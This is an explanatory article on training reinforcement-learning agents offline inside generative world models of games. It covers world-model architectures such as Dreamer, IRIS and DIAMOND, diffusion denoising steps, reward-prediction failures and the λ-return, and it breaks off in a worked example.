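# Training reinforcement-learning agents offline on game states produced by generative models

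## What it means to train an agent offline on generated game states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. Researchers have long tested it on games because games have scores and can be restarted. The agent normally practises in the game itself, but it can also practise on the predictions of a generative model. Researchers train this model on recordings of play until it predicts what the game would do next. The agent is trained offline if it has no contact with the real game until its final test.

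### The basic terms, in one arcade game

In a game like Breakout, a ball bounces around the screen, the player slides a paddle along the bottom to keep the ball in play, and every brick it hits vanishes and scores a point.

The state is everything about the game at one instant that affects what happens next: the position and velocity of the ball, the position of the paddle, the bricks still standing, and the lives left. The observation is the part the player receives, here one image of the screen. A single image shows the ball's position but not its direction, so an agent that sees only one frame cannot tell whether the ball is rising or falling. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds such models, treats state as the full underlying reality, which no agent inside the world sees directly. The field uses the term more loosely. A "generated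 state" may be an image, a compressed code that represents an image, or a text description, as long as it was produced by a model rather than the real game.

At each step the agent picks an action: left, right or stay. Its policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The reward is one point for a brick and zero otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the subject, write the agent's goal as making the expected return as large as possible:

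J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that breaks bricks at steps 10, 40 and 100 gets a discounted return of 0.90 + 0.67 + 0.37, or about 1.94, while its game score is 3. Discounting is used for training, and a final test normally reports the undiscounted score.

The expectation runs over every course a game could take, and the probability of any one course τ is a product:

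p(τ) = d₀(s₀) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here d₀ gives the probability of each starting position, and T gives the probability of each next state. Training changes π but not T, which the game fixes. Ordinarily, the only way to sample from T is to play the game.

A world model is a learned substitute for the transition function T, and usually for the reward as well. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system with learned parameters θ that approximates p_θ(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ). Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state, the next observation and the reward. For a game, it generally also has to predict when the episode ends. For example, an agent can't learn to use a paddle from a model in which the ball never drops off the screen.

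The model can take its own predicted state and the agent's next action and generate another state. A chain of these states is an imagined rollout, and its number of steps is the horizon. Training in imagination means running reinforcement learning on such rollouts. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) defines it as having no contact with the environment "during the policy update step itself". Under this definition, the agent can still return to the real game between updates to collect fresh data for the model.

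In offline training, as Levine and colleagues define it, the agent learns from a dataset that is collected once and does not change during training. The policy is used in the real environment only after training ends. The similar term "off-policy" means only that the agent can learn from data gathered by another policy, and most off-policy methods keep gathering data during training.

### Four ways to use a generated state

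People use generative models of games in at least four ways, and the results do not transfer freely from one to another.

| Arrangement | What the agent learns from | New real play during training | Offline training on generated states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed generated set | A batch of generated transitions, produced once | None | Yes |
| Imagination in a frozen model | Rollouts in which the model responds to the agent's own actions | None | Yes |
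| Refreshed-model training | The same kind of rollouts, from a model that new play keeps updating | Repeated | No |
| Planning only | No generated training data; the model looks ahead during play | Varies | No |

The clearest case of a fixed generated set comes from outside games. In *Synthetic Experience Replay*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2023) worked with standard recordings of simulated walking robots and mazes. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples by gradual denoising, on single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. They then generated five million transitions per dataset and ran three existing offline algorithms on the generated data alone. On the walking tasks, the average scores were 60.0, 63.7 and 92.6, close to the 59.0, 62.1 and 92.9 that the same algorithms reached on the real recordings. But the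 states in these tests are short lists of numbers, which are much easier to generate than a game screen, and the generated actions follow the pattern of the recorded ones. An agent trained on such a set also cannot try an action and observe the result.

When an agent trains in imagination inside a frozen world model, it chooses an action, the model generates the consequence, and the agent chooses again. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) follows this design. Its world model learns from a fixed dataset and is then frozen, and the agent practices only inside it before being tested on unseen levels. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used the same arrangement for Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings.

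In refreshed-model training, the agent also learns from generated states, but it periodically plays the real game, and the new play is added to the model's training data. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) recommends such a loop for hard tasks because some parts of a world can be observed only after the agent has learned to reach them. The paper puts less weight on another benefit of the loop, which offline training lacks. When the agent drifts towards situations that the model predicts badly, the next round of real play supplies data from those situations to correct the model.

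With planning only, the program learns a model and uses it to compare possible futures when choosing an action. Levine and colleagues describe this as a common form of model-based reinforcement learning. MuZero, a DeepMind system for board games and Atari, partly fits this category because it searches ahead in a learned model. Zidan and colleagues say this model predicts only the quantities relevant to planning. MuZero also learns from its own games, so its results reflect more than planning alone.

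Only experiments with a fixed generated set or a frozen model test whether an agent can train offline on generated states. Success with a refreshed model shows that generated states can provide a useful training signal, but not that a fixed set of recordings would have been enough.

Some algorithms can be run either offline or online, so an algorithm's name does not always show which arrangement an experiment used. *Synthetic Experience Replay* also has an online version, which keeps updating its diffusion model on new play. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) rebuilds three methods that normally gather their own data, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and MuZero, to learn from a fixed buffer with no interaction. If researchers save an agent at many points in training, test each version in the real game and report the best one, they have used the real game to choose the agent, even though it supplied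 no training data. In a strictly offline experiment, they fix the stopping point beforehand.

### Why not just play the game?

For many games, there is no good practical reason to train offline. A simple arcade game runs quickly, and nobody gets hurt when the agent loses. Levine and colleagues instead point to robotics and healthcare, where each trial costs money, and to driving and medicine, where a half-trained policy is dangerous. Hafner and colleagues add that with a physical robot, somebody has to reset the scene and supply rewards in real time. Games stand in for these settings, and researchers can test the finished agent in the real game. Some games are also slow to play. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond in Minecraft.

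If recordings are plentiful, an agent can be trained by behaviour cloning, which teaches it to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. But recordings miss most of what can happen in a game. A good Breakout player seldom lets the ball get far from the paddle, so the recordings rarely show how to recover when it does. When a cloned agent makes a small mistake, it lands in a position the data never covered, and so makes further mistakes.

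Levine and colleagues quote a result for the case where the recordings give the best action for every state in them and the clone errs with probability ε on states of that kind. Over a game of H steps, the best possible guarantee on the clone's expected number of mistakes is C + H²ε, where C is a constant. If the learner could visit new states itself and receive the right action for those, the guarantee would improve to C + Hε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the part that depends on H is 10 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. These are worst-case guarantees, and real agents may do far better, but they show how much interacting with the environment can improve the guarantee.

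A world model can replace some of the agent's contact with the environment. It can generate the state in which the ball is nearly lost, and the agent can practise the recovery. It can also predict what would have followed if the player had moved left instead. The quality of such predictions depends on coverage, meaning how much of the space of states and actions the recordings contain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, distinguish predicting what usually comes next from predicting what would come next if someone set the action from outside. Logged data support the second kind of prediction only if they include the alternative actions and no hidden factor influenced both the player's choice and the outcome. A game that logs every key press and everything the player could see comes close to meeting these conditions. Gameplay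 videos from the internet fall short because they lack the actions, which a second model has to guess.

Nobody can certify in advance that a set of recordings covers enough to train a near-optimal policy. Levine and colleagues knew of no useful condition on a dataset that would guarantee such a policy, and they assumed adequate coverage for the rest of their tutorial.

### From Dyna to *World Models*

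The idea that a mind reasons by running a small model of the world goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943. Its best-known early form in reinforcement learning is Dyna, which Sutton (1990) tested on a navigation task in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*. A Dyna agent takes a real step, uses it to update both its policy and its model, then takes hypothetical steps in the model and learns from them by the same rule.

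Sutton's companion summary, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, gives results for a six-by-nine-cell maze with a reward only at the goal. Sutton compared agents that took 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for each real one. The agent that took 100 had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip. The agent that took none improved much more slowly, because each early trip taught it only one more step of the route, working back from the goal.

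Dyna is refreshed-model training, so its model can adapt when the environment changes. In another of Sutton's experiments, he blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two of the three Dyna variants found the longer path after about 800 steps. If he had frozen the model at step 1,000, its hypothetical steps would have kept passing through the new wall.

Sutton's models were tables with an entry for each state and action, which was feasible for 54 cells but would require far too many entries for a screen of pixels. By 2018 neural networks could compress images and predict the compressed codes. Ha and Schmidhuber used such networks to learn a model of a scenario in the shooter Doom from recordings of random play. They trained an agent entirely inside this model and then moved it to the real game, where it survived well past the required time. Because they made the recordings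 first and kept the model fixed while the agent trained, their work is an early example of the frozen-model arrangement in games.

### What counts as good enough

The most important measure of success is the real return, which is the score the agent earns in the real game after training. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) calls an agent's performance on first contact with reality the "gold standard metric" for a model used to train agents, but concedes that one final number is little help in diagnosing what went wrong. Timor and colleagues write the real return as J(π, M), where M is the true environment, and the return inside the learned model M̂ as J(π, M̂). Training increases J(π, M̂), but a high score inside the model is no replacement for a high real return.

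An agent's return in the real game is hard to interpret without baselines. The least demanding is behaviour cloning on the same recordings, and an agent that does no better has gained nothing from practising on generated states. Offline reinforcement learning on the real data alone is a more demanding baseline. It estimates from the recorded transitions which actions lead to high returns and generates no states, so any advantage over it is evidence that the generated states helped. Training another agent in the real game, where that is possible, shows how much return is lost by using generated states instead.

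Suppose, with hypothetical scores, that an agent trained on generated Breakout scores 40, a clone 30, an offline learner trained directly on the recordings 45, and an agent trained in the real game 200. The first agent learned something from the generated states, since it beat the clone, but training directly on the recordings worked better. The generated states are good enough to be useful if an agent trained on them beats both the clone and the offline learner. The gap between its score and 200 measures how far it still falls short of an agent trained in the real game.

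A comparison has to use the same recordings throughout, because their quality can affect the scores more than anything else. In tests by Lu and colleagues, one offline algorithm controlling one simulated robot scored 11.3 when it learned from random behaviour and 90.8 when it learned from a mixture of middling and expert behaviour.

### Why a realistic picture does not settle it

Pixel accuracy is a poor measure of whether an agent can learn from a world model. If the Breakout ball covers 10 pixels of a 160-by-210 screen, a model that leaves it out still gets 99.97% of the pixels right, but no agent could learn the game from it. Painting every brick the wrong colour would produce a far larger pixel error, yet it might not harm the agent's learning.

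Measurements on real models are consistent with this, though they come from robotics. In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 14 world models on 16 measures of video quality and also tested them as sources of training data, as substitutes for a simulator and as planners. Models with high visual quality did not reliably perform well on these tasks. Yu and colleagues reviewed this and related work and concluded that pixels are "neither necessary nor sufficient".

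A model doesn't need to produce realistic images to be useful for training. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, notes that a compact model may output no interpretable image and still help an agent learn from less data. The principle of value equivalence explains why. Agents commonly learn by estimating the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If two models yield the same estimates for every policy and value function under consideration, they are interchangeable for the agent, even if they look different. The all-grey Breakout meets this standard if the bounces and points are right. An agent passes through many policies as it trains, and the model has to work for all of them, so the standard is stricter than it sounds.

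Value equivalence, stated this way, leaves out one reason that appearance matters. An agent trained on generated images must eventually play from real ones. If the two differ in ways that affect its network's output, the agent can fail in the real game even if the model simulated every bounce correctly.

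## How a generative model predicts the next game state

World models for games use several kinds of generative network, which differ in which details they lose and how much computation they need per frame. Both differences matter when an agent trains on millions of frames.

Most of the systems below come from refreshed-model training, but the way they predict frames also applies offline. *Horizon Imagination* (Cohen, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) notes that with a fixed set of recordings, researchers train the same parts in sequence, first the network that compresses screens, then the network that predicts, and then the agent.

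### One prediction, step by step

Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, built IRIS, an Atari agent whose world model works in clearly separate stages. One step of Breakout goes like this:

1. An encoder network compresses the screen, a 64-by-64 colour image made of 12,288 numbers, into 16 tokens. Each token is an entry in a learned table of codes.
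2. The model adds the agent's action, such as "left", to the end of the token sequence.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, predicts the 16 tokens of the next screen one at a time.
4. A decoder network turns those tokens back into an image.
5. The same transformer predicts the reward, which should be positive if a brick has broken, and whether the episode is over, which it should be if the ball has dropped past the paddle.

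The agent then chooses its next action based on the decoded image, the model adds the predicted tokens and the new action to its sequence, and the cycle repeats. Each rollout starts from a recorded frame and stops after a fixed number of steps, or sooner if the model predicts the end of the episode.

Other designs leave out some of these stages. The Dreamer agents choose actions directly from the compressed code, so their models don't have to generate images while the agent trains. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) describes DIAMOND, a system that predicts pixels directly, without a compressed code.

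### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder that squeezes an image x into a short code z, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, q(z | x), and training minimises

L = −E[ ln p(x | z) ] + β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is the error in the rebuilt image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it acts as a penalty on information. The more information the code contains about a particular image, the further its distribution moves from the default distribution p(z), and the larger the penalty becomes. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight.

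This network compresses the current screen into a code but doesn't predict the next screen, so Ha and Schmidhuber added a memory network that predicts the next code from past codes and actions. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) still treats their split into a visual module, a memory and a controller as the standard formulation. The Dreaming Variational Autoencoder, which researchers tried on strategy games, belongs to the same family of models.

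The approach handles small objects poorly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a white ball covers one pixel of a black 64-by-64 screen and could be anywhere. With a standard squared-error loss, leaving the ball out adds ½ · 1² = 0.5 to the loss. Encoding which of the 4,096 pixels it occupies adds ln 4,096, or about 8.3, to the KL divergence. At β = 1, the network gets a lower loss by dropping the ball. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty falls to 0.83, which is still too high for a one-pixel ball but low enough for a four-pixel ball, because leaving that out would add 2.0. In a real game, earlier frames narrow down where the ball can be, so the KL penalty is smaller, but the bias against small objects remains.

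*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner et al., 2020) suggests that its agent, DreamerV2, may have had a problem of this kind. DreamerV2 matched or beat the agents it was compared with on most Atari games but fell behind on Video Pinball, where the ball is a single pixel.

Variational autoencoders are cheap to run, since encoding or decoding a frame takes one pass through a network.

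### Recurrent latent models

DreamerV2 and its successor DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, train the compression and the memory together. Three equations define the core of the model:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The memory hₜ summarises everything so far. The code zₜ is computed from the memory and the current image, while ẑₜ is a prediction of zₜ from the memory alone. In training, the real image is available, so the model can compute zₜ and learn to bring ẑₜ close to it. In imagination there is no image, so the model continues from ẑₜ. Small additional networks use the memory and the code to predict the image, the reward and whether the episode continues.

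The loss for DreamerV2 is the autoencoder loss with two extra terms:

L = E Σₜ [ −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(γₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + β · KL( q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ) ]

Here γₜ is the discount factor, which is zero in the training data when an episode ends. The default distribution is now the memory's prediction, so the code is penalized only for information that the memory did not predict. For example, tracking a ball on a steady path adds almost nothing to the penalty.

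A model can shrink the KL term by making better predictions or by putting less information into the code. The second is harmful, so DreamerV2 weights the two 0.8 to 0.2 in favour of prediction. This improved results on 44 of 55 Atari games and worsened them on 6. DreamerV3 uses weights of 1 and 0.1, and switches both pressures off when the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so the code can hold a little unpredicted information without penalty. Hafner and colleagues wanted one setting for all games, although detailed 3D scenes need strong pressure to discard irrelevant detail and games with a static background need weak pressure because single pixels may matter.

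In DreamerV2, the codes are categorical, with 32 variables that can each take 32 values. They worked better than codes drawn from bell curves on 42 of the 55 games. The researchers did not know why, but one of their suggestions is that a bell curve fits badly when several different next images are possible, because it has only one peak.

These models take far less computation to run than the others that reach good Atari scores. DreamerV2 can run 2,500 rollouts in parallel on one GPU because it generates no images when it predicts future states. In a training run of under ten days, it generated 468 billion compressed states, about 10,000 for every real input it received.

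Long memory is harder, since all the model's information about the past has to fit into hₜ. *Facing Off World Model Backbones* (2023), a comparison of sequence networks, tested this in a simple grid world. The agent sees a coloured square in a room, passes distractors of random colours in a hallway, and earns a reward only if it ends on a square of the original colour. When a Dreamer-style recurrent model imagined the walk, its reward predictions were close to random guessing. A transformer had some success when given the whole real sequence but also failed in imagination. The main error in both was losing track of the agent's position. Only a model built on S4, a network designed for long sequences, predicted the rewards accurately.

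### Transformers over image tokens

IRIS treats the game as a language whose words are pieces of screen. Its encoder outputs 16 vectors y¹ to y¹⁶, and the model replaces each one with the index of the nearest entry e in the learned table:

zᵏ = argminᵢ ‖ yᵏ − eᵢ ‖

The transformer then predicts the tokens of the next screen in order, and each prediction takes into account the tokens already chosen:

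p(zₜ₊₁ | past) = Πₖ p(zᵏₜ₊₁ | z≤ₜ, a≤ₜ, z¹ₜ₊₁, …, zᵏ⁻¹ₜ₊₁)

Training minimises the cross-entropy, −Σₖ ln p(zᵏₜ₊₁ | …), which is small when the model gives high probability to the actual next tokens. A language model that predicts StarCraft states as text is trained the same way.

Because each token depends on those before it, the model can generate one definite outcome instead of an average of several. Micheli and colleagues started four rollouts of *Kung-Fu Master* from the same frame, which showed only the player, and the model generated different numbers and types of opponents in each.

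IRIS uses tokens to save computation, but they lose detail. The computation in a standard transformer grows with the square of the sequence length, and a 64-by-64 screen has 256 times as many pixels as IRIS has tokens. Alonso and colleagues trained IRIS and DIAMOND on the same 100,000 frames of expert play and compared the frames they generated. In the IRIS version of Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy and into a reward again within four frames. In Breakout, the bricks and the score changed from frame to frame for no reason. DIAMOND made none of these errors. They cover only a few pixels, but an agent can hardly learn to collect rewards and avoid enemies if one keeps turning into the other.

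### Diffusion and flow matching

Flow matching is a simple version of diffusion, and Hafner and colleagues used it for Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent. Training takes a real frame x₁ and a frame of random noise x₀, and mixes them:

x_τ = (1 − τ) x₀ + τ x₁

The signal level τ runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, the clean frame. The network f sees the mixture and learns to predict the velocity, which is the direction from the noise to the data:

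L = ‖ f(x_τ, τ) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

To generate a frame, the model starts with fresh noise and takes K steps of size d = 1/K:

x_{τ+d} = x_τ + f(x_τ, τ) · d

For example, if a pixel starts at −0.6 and should end at 1.0, the velocity is 1.6. Four steps of size 0.25 move it to −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. In a world model, the network also receives the past frames and actions and uses them to turn the noise into the next frame.

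If the model predicted the velocity perfectly, one step would be enough, but when the future is uncertain, a single step blurs the possible outcomes together. Suppose the ball is equally likely to go left or right, so that a certain pixel will be either 1 or 0. When the image is still pure noise, the prediction with the lowest average error points to the mean of the two outcomes, so a single full step sets the pixel to 0.5 and leaves a grey smear in both places. With several smaller steps, the image first moves slightly towards one outcome, the next prediction builds on that, and the ball ends up in one place.

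DIAMOND uses a different formulation of diffusion, but its one-step predictions also average over possible next frames. In Boxing, with one denoising step, the model blurred the opponent, whose moves it could not predict, but drew the agent's own boxer sharply because it received that boxer's actions as input. Alonso and colleagues therefore chose three steps per frame.

The same researchers also measured picture quality and speed on recordings of the shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. For quality, they used the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares statistical features of real and generated clips. A lower FVD is better.

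| Model | Family | FVD | Frames generated per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Recurrent latent | 509.1 | 266.7 |
| IRIS, 16 tokens | Transformer | 110.1 | 4.2 |
| IRIS, 64 tokens | Transformer | 85.7 | 1.5 |
| DIAMOND, 20 steps | Diffusion | 34.8 | 7.4 |

No agent was trained in these models, so the table shows only what each family loses in exchange for speed. Alonso and colleagues attribute both DreamerV3's speed and its poor image quality to sampling the parts of a prediction independently rather than jointly. On Atari, a full training run took 2.9 days for DIAMOND, 4.1 for IRIS, and less than one for DreamerV3.

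A model can generate good images but have a poor memory. The Atari version of DIAMOND uses only the last four frames. In the *Counter-Strike* version, when a player walks up to a wall, the model may generate a new weapon or a different part of the map because the earlier scene is no longer in its memory. The model also makes mistakes with rare events. Players in the recordings seldom pressed jump again in mid-air, so the model never learned that the game ignores the second press, and it lets players jump again. Dreamer 4 has a longer memory of 9.6 seconds, but items in its Minecraft inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time.

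### How many denoising steps a game needs

Each diffusion step is a pass through a large network, so taking fewer steps speeds up generation, but it degrades the video if nothing else changes. Hafner and colleagues started with a Minecraft model that took 64 steps per frame and generated 0.8 frames per second, while the game runs at 20. Cutting the steps to four raised the speed to 9.1 frames per second but worsened the Fréchet video distance (FVD, where lower is better) from 306 to 875.

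They recovered most of the quality with a shortcut model, which receives the step size d as an additional input. For the smallest step, it learns the ordinary velocity. For any larger step, its target is the average of the velocities b′ and b″ that it predicts for two consecutive steps of half the size:

v_target = (b′ + b″) / 2

This teaches the network to reach in one step the point it would have reached in two smaller steps. With four steps, the FVD fell back to 329. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar method, which first trains an ordinary flow-matching model and then teaches it to take larger steps.

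Cohen and colleagues' Horizon Imagination reduces computation differently, by denoising several future frames at once. Normally, a model finishes one frame before it starts the next. Here, each pass through the network advances a group of frames, with the near ones ahead of the far ones. The agent therefore has to choose actions from frames that are still noisy, and revise those choices as the frames become clearer. Drawing new random numbers to select the actions at every pass would keep changing the actions and destabilise the frames that depend on them, so Cohen and colleagues fix the random numbers at the start. An action can then change only when the agent's action probabilities change. Removing this mechanism lowered scores substantially, most of all in Boxing and Gopher.

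The experiments covered four Atari games and four 3D environments from the Craftium set, with five training runs for each. Agents learned well with 32 denoising passes per 32-frame rollout, or one per frame, and the researchers concluded that one pass per frame is generally enough. With 16 passes, scores stayed about as high, and training time on Atari fell from about 27 hours to 19.

Even at half a pass per frame, their schedule updates each frame two or three times, because each pass advances several frames. None of the agents trained with more than 32 passes, so the experiment didn't test whether a larger budget would have raised the scores. Alonso and colleagues compared three steps with one in DIAMOND. With one step, the score fell from 86.9 to 41.9 in Boxing and from 132.5 to 50.8 in Breakout, even though one-step Breakout frames look fine, but it rose in Asterix. They ran the one-step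 version only once per game, so these numbers are noisy. One step can be enough on Atari, depending on the game and the model.

Cohen and colleagues also found that extra steps can make the video look better while moving it further from the recording. This can happen because a grey smear can have a lower average error than a sharp image. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a grey guess of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, while a sharp guess is wrong half the time and has an average squared error of 0.5.

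### Slowing the drift in long rollouts

A model trained only on clean past frames must use its own slightly flawed output as input during a rollout. The flaws carry into the next prediction and grow.

Diffusion forcing addresses this during training by giving each frame in a sequence its own random noise level. The model learns to predict a frame from a history in which some frames are clean and others are very noisy, similar to the history it receives in a rollout. Horizon Imagination, Dreamer 4 and *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* all train this way. Cohen and colleagues also leave the opening frames clean in a fifth of the training sequences, because a rollout starts from real frames.

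Dreamer 4 also adds a little noise to past frames while it generates new ones. The noise hides small flaws in those frames, and the model learned during training to work with a slightly noisy history.

Another remedy is to change what the network predicts. The velocity x₁ − x₀ contains the random noise x₀, so a network that predicts velocity has to output a lot of fine, grainy detail. Hafner and colleagues argue that this causes subtle errors that build up from frame to frame. Their network predicts the clean frame x̂₁ instead, and the velocity follows when needed:

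v = (x̂₁ − x_τ) / (1 − τ)

The test used generated Minecraft videos of 20 seconds, scored by Fréchet video distance (FVD), where lower is better. Predicting the clean frame instead of the velocity barely changed the FVD, from 329 to 326. Computing the loss on the clean frame as well lowered it to 151, and weighting the less noisy examples more heavily lowered it to 102. The finished model scored 57, compared with 124 for the same design with velocity predictions and losses.

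Alonso and colleagues found something similar with an older type of diffusion model, which predicts the noise. When the input is nearly all noise, such a network can do well by copying its input, so it learns little about the next frame. They trained this type and their own model, DIAMOND, on 100,000 frames of Breakout and ran each for 1,000 steps. The noise-predicting model drifted more with ten denoising steps per frame than DIAMOND did with one.

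Rounding to the nearest entry in a table of discrete tokens removes small errors. But an error large enough to change the token can replace an enemy with a reward in the predicted game state.

### Why rewards and endings can go wrong while the picture looks right

The agent learns from the model's predictions of rewards and of when the game ends, which can be wrong even when every frame looks convincing. IRIS makes these predictions with the same transformer that predicts the screen. DIAMOND and Horizon Imagination use a separate, smaller network that reads the frames. Cohen and colleagues prefer a separate network because one large model of the game can then serve many tasks, each with its own small reward predictor.

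Nothing in the training forces the predicted rewards to match the generated frames. When a red brick breaks in DIAMOND's version of Breakout, the score on the generated screen correctly goes up by 7, but the agent isn't trained on that number. Its reward comes from a separate network, which only classifies each step as −1, 0 or 1. That network is trained on real frames but applied to generated ones, so a flaw too small for a person to notice could still change its output.

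A predictor that takes a shared code as input can use only the information in that code. If training on the image loss leaves a tiny ball out of the code, the reward predictor has no information about the ball. In DreamerV2, the code depends mostly on the learning signal from the images. Blocking that signal hurt performance on 51 of 55 games, while blocking the signal from the rewards hurt it on 22 and helped on 15.

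Rare rewards are hard to predict even when the code is good. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) traces this to the squared-error loss. Suppose the true reward is 1 at step 50 and 0 everywhere else. A model that predicts the reward one step late is wrong by 1 at two steps, for a total error of 2, while a model that predicts no reward has a total error of 1. Unless the model can get the timing exactly right, it has a lower loss if it predicts no reward.

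In Crafter, a simple 2D game modelled on Minecraft, DreamerV3's reward predictor missed most of the rewards for achievements, even though the game is deterministic and the agent can see everything it needs. In a simulated robot task with several stages, the predictor did not reliably detect when the second stage was complete, and the agent got stuck after the first.

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to spread each recorded reward over neighbouring steps before training, while keeping the total the same. A prediction that is slightly early or late is then penalised less. This smoothing improved reward prediction for 15 of the 19 Crafter achievements that the agents reached. But the agents scored lower in Crafter than they did without smoothing when it was one of the two kinds that spread rewards backwards as well as forwards in time. The researchers think this happened because the model had to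 predict rewards before they occurred, and began to predict some that never did. Training the model on more sequences that contain rewards also helped in the robot task, but less than smoothing did.

Endings are also rare, since each episode has at most one. DreamerV2 picks its training sequences so that enough of them include the end of an episode. In imagined games, it multiplies later rewards by the predicted probability that the game continues. If the model predicts only a 10% chance that a fatal move ends the game, 90% of the reward imagined after the agent's death still counts.

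Robotics researchers have described a related failure, in which a model's predictions do not distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) calls such a model "failure-insensitive". In an example from *WMPO* (2025), a robot tries to fit a square onto a stick, and the generated frames are accurate until the last one, which fails to show the square getting stuck. Such cases were rare in that project's validation data, but the last frame determines whether the attempt earns a reward. In Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues train the agent's behaviour on recordings rich in successes, but they train the part that predicts the game only on an unselected sample, because otherwise it might generate overly optimistic outcomes.

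Accurate reward prediction may matter more when agents train on a fixed dataset than when they keep collecting new data. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) compared several designs of world model and found that, when agents kept collecting new data, errors in the predicted images correlated closely with final scores, while errors in the predicted rewards did not. Lee and colleagues report that, for models trained on a fixed dataset, the same work found a strong correlation between reward prediction and performance, although the tasks all had frequent rewards. A plausible explanation is that new real play corrects falsely predicted rewards, which cannot happen offline.

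## How an agent learns from generated states

Research on games mostly trains agents inside a world model, rather than on a fixed set of generated transitions.

### The training loop

Besides the world model, training in imagination usually involves a policy network, also called the actor, and a value network V, or critic. The critic estimates the return that the current policy would collect from a given state onward.

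For offline training, researchers first train the world model on the recordings and freeze it. They then repeat these steps:

1. Draw a state from the recordings, together with the few frames before it.
2. Roll the policy forward. The policy picks an action, and the model generates the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends. This continues for H steps or until a predicted ending.
3. Score the rollout by computing a return for every state in it.
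4. Move the value network's estimates towards those returns.
5. Make an action more likely if the return that followed it beat the value network's estimate, and less likely if it fell short.

Alonso and colleagues trained DIAMOND, an Atari agent with a diffusion model, on 32 rollouts of up to 15 steps in each update. DIAMOND is a refreshed-model system, so its loop also includes real play and further training of the model. Over a full run, the agent took 100,000 steps in the real game and up to 192 million in the model, or up to about 1,900 generated steps for each real one. Running the policy in the model took 306 of each update's 340 milliseconds, so a faster world model would shorten training considerably.

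Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, uses the offline version of the loop. Hafner and colleagues start from a policy that already imitates the recorded players, then update only the policy and the value network.

### Scoring a rollout with the λ-return

The simplest score for a rollout is the sum of its rewards. But a 15-step rollout stops long before most games end, and it may contain no reward at all. Another option is to take one reward and add the value network's estimate for the next state, but then any error in that estimate goes straight into the score. The λ-return (lambda-return) is a compromise. In DIAMOND's version, it is

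Λₜ = rₜ + γ (1 − dₜ) [ (1 − λ) V(xₜ₊₁) + λ Λₜ₊₁ ]  for t < H

Λ_H = V(x_H)

Here xₜ is the state, rₜ is the predicted reward, γ is the discount factor, and dₜ is 1 if the model predicts that the episode ends and 0 otherwise. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight goes to the rest of the rollout instead of the value network's estimate for the next state.

Each λ-return depends on the one after it, so the calculation runs backwards from the end. Take a three-step rollout of Breakout with made-up numbers, in which the second action breaks a brick. The rewards are 0, 1 and 0, the episode does not end, and the value network gives the four states 1.5, 2.5, 1.0 and 2.0. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5:

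Λ₃ = V(x₃) = 2.0

Λ₂ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 2.0) = 1.80

Λ₁ = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.80) = 2.26

Λ₀ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 2.26) ≈ 2.14

| State | Reward for the action taken there | Value estimate | λ-return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 0 | 1.5 | 2.14 | +0.64 |
| x₁ | 1 | 2.5 | 2.26 | −0.24 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1.0 | 1.80 | +0.80 |

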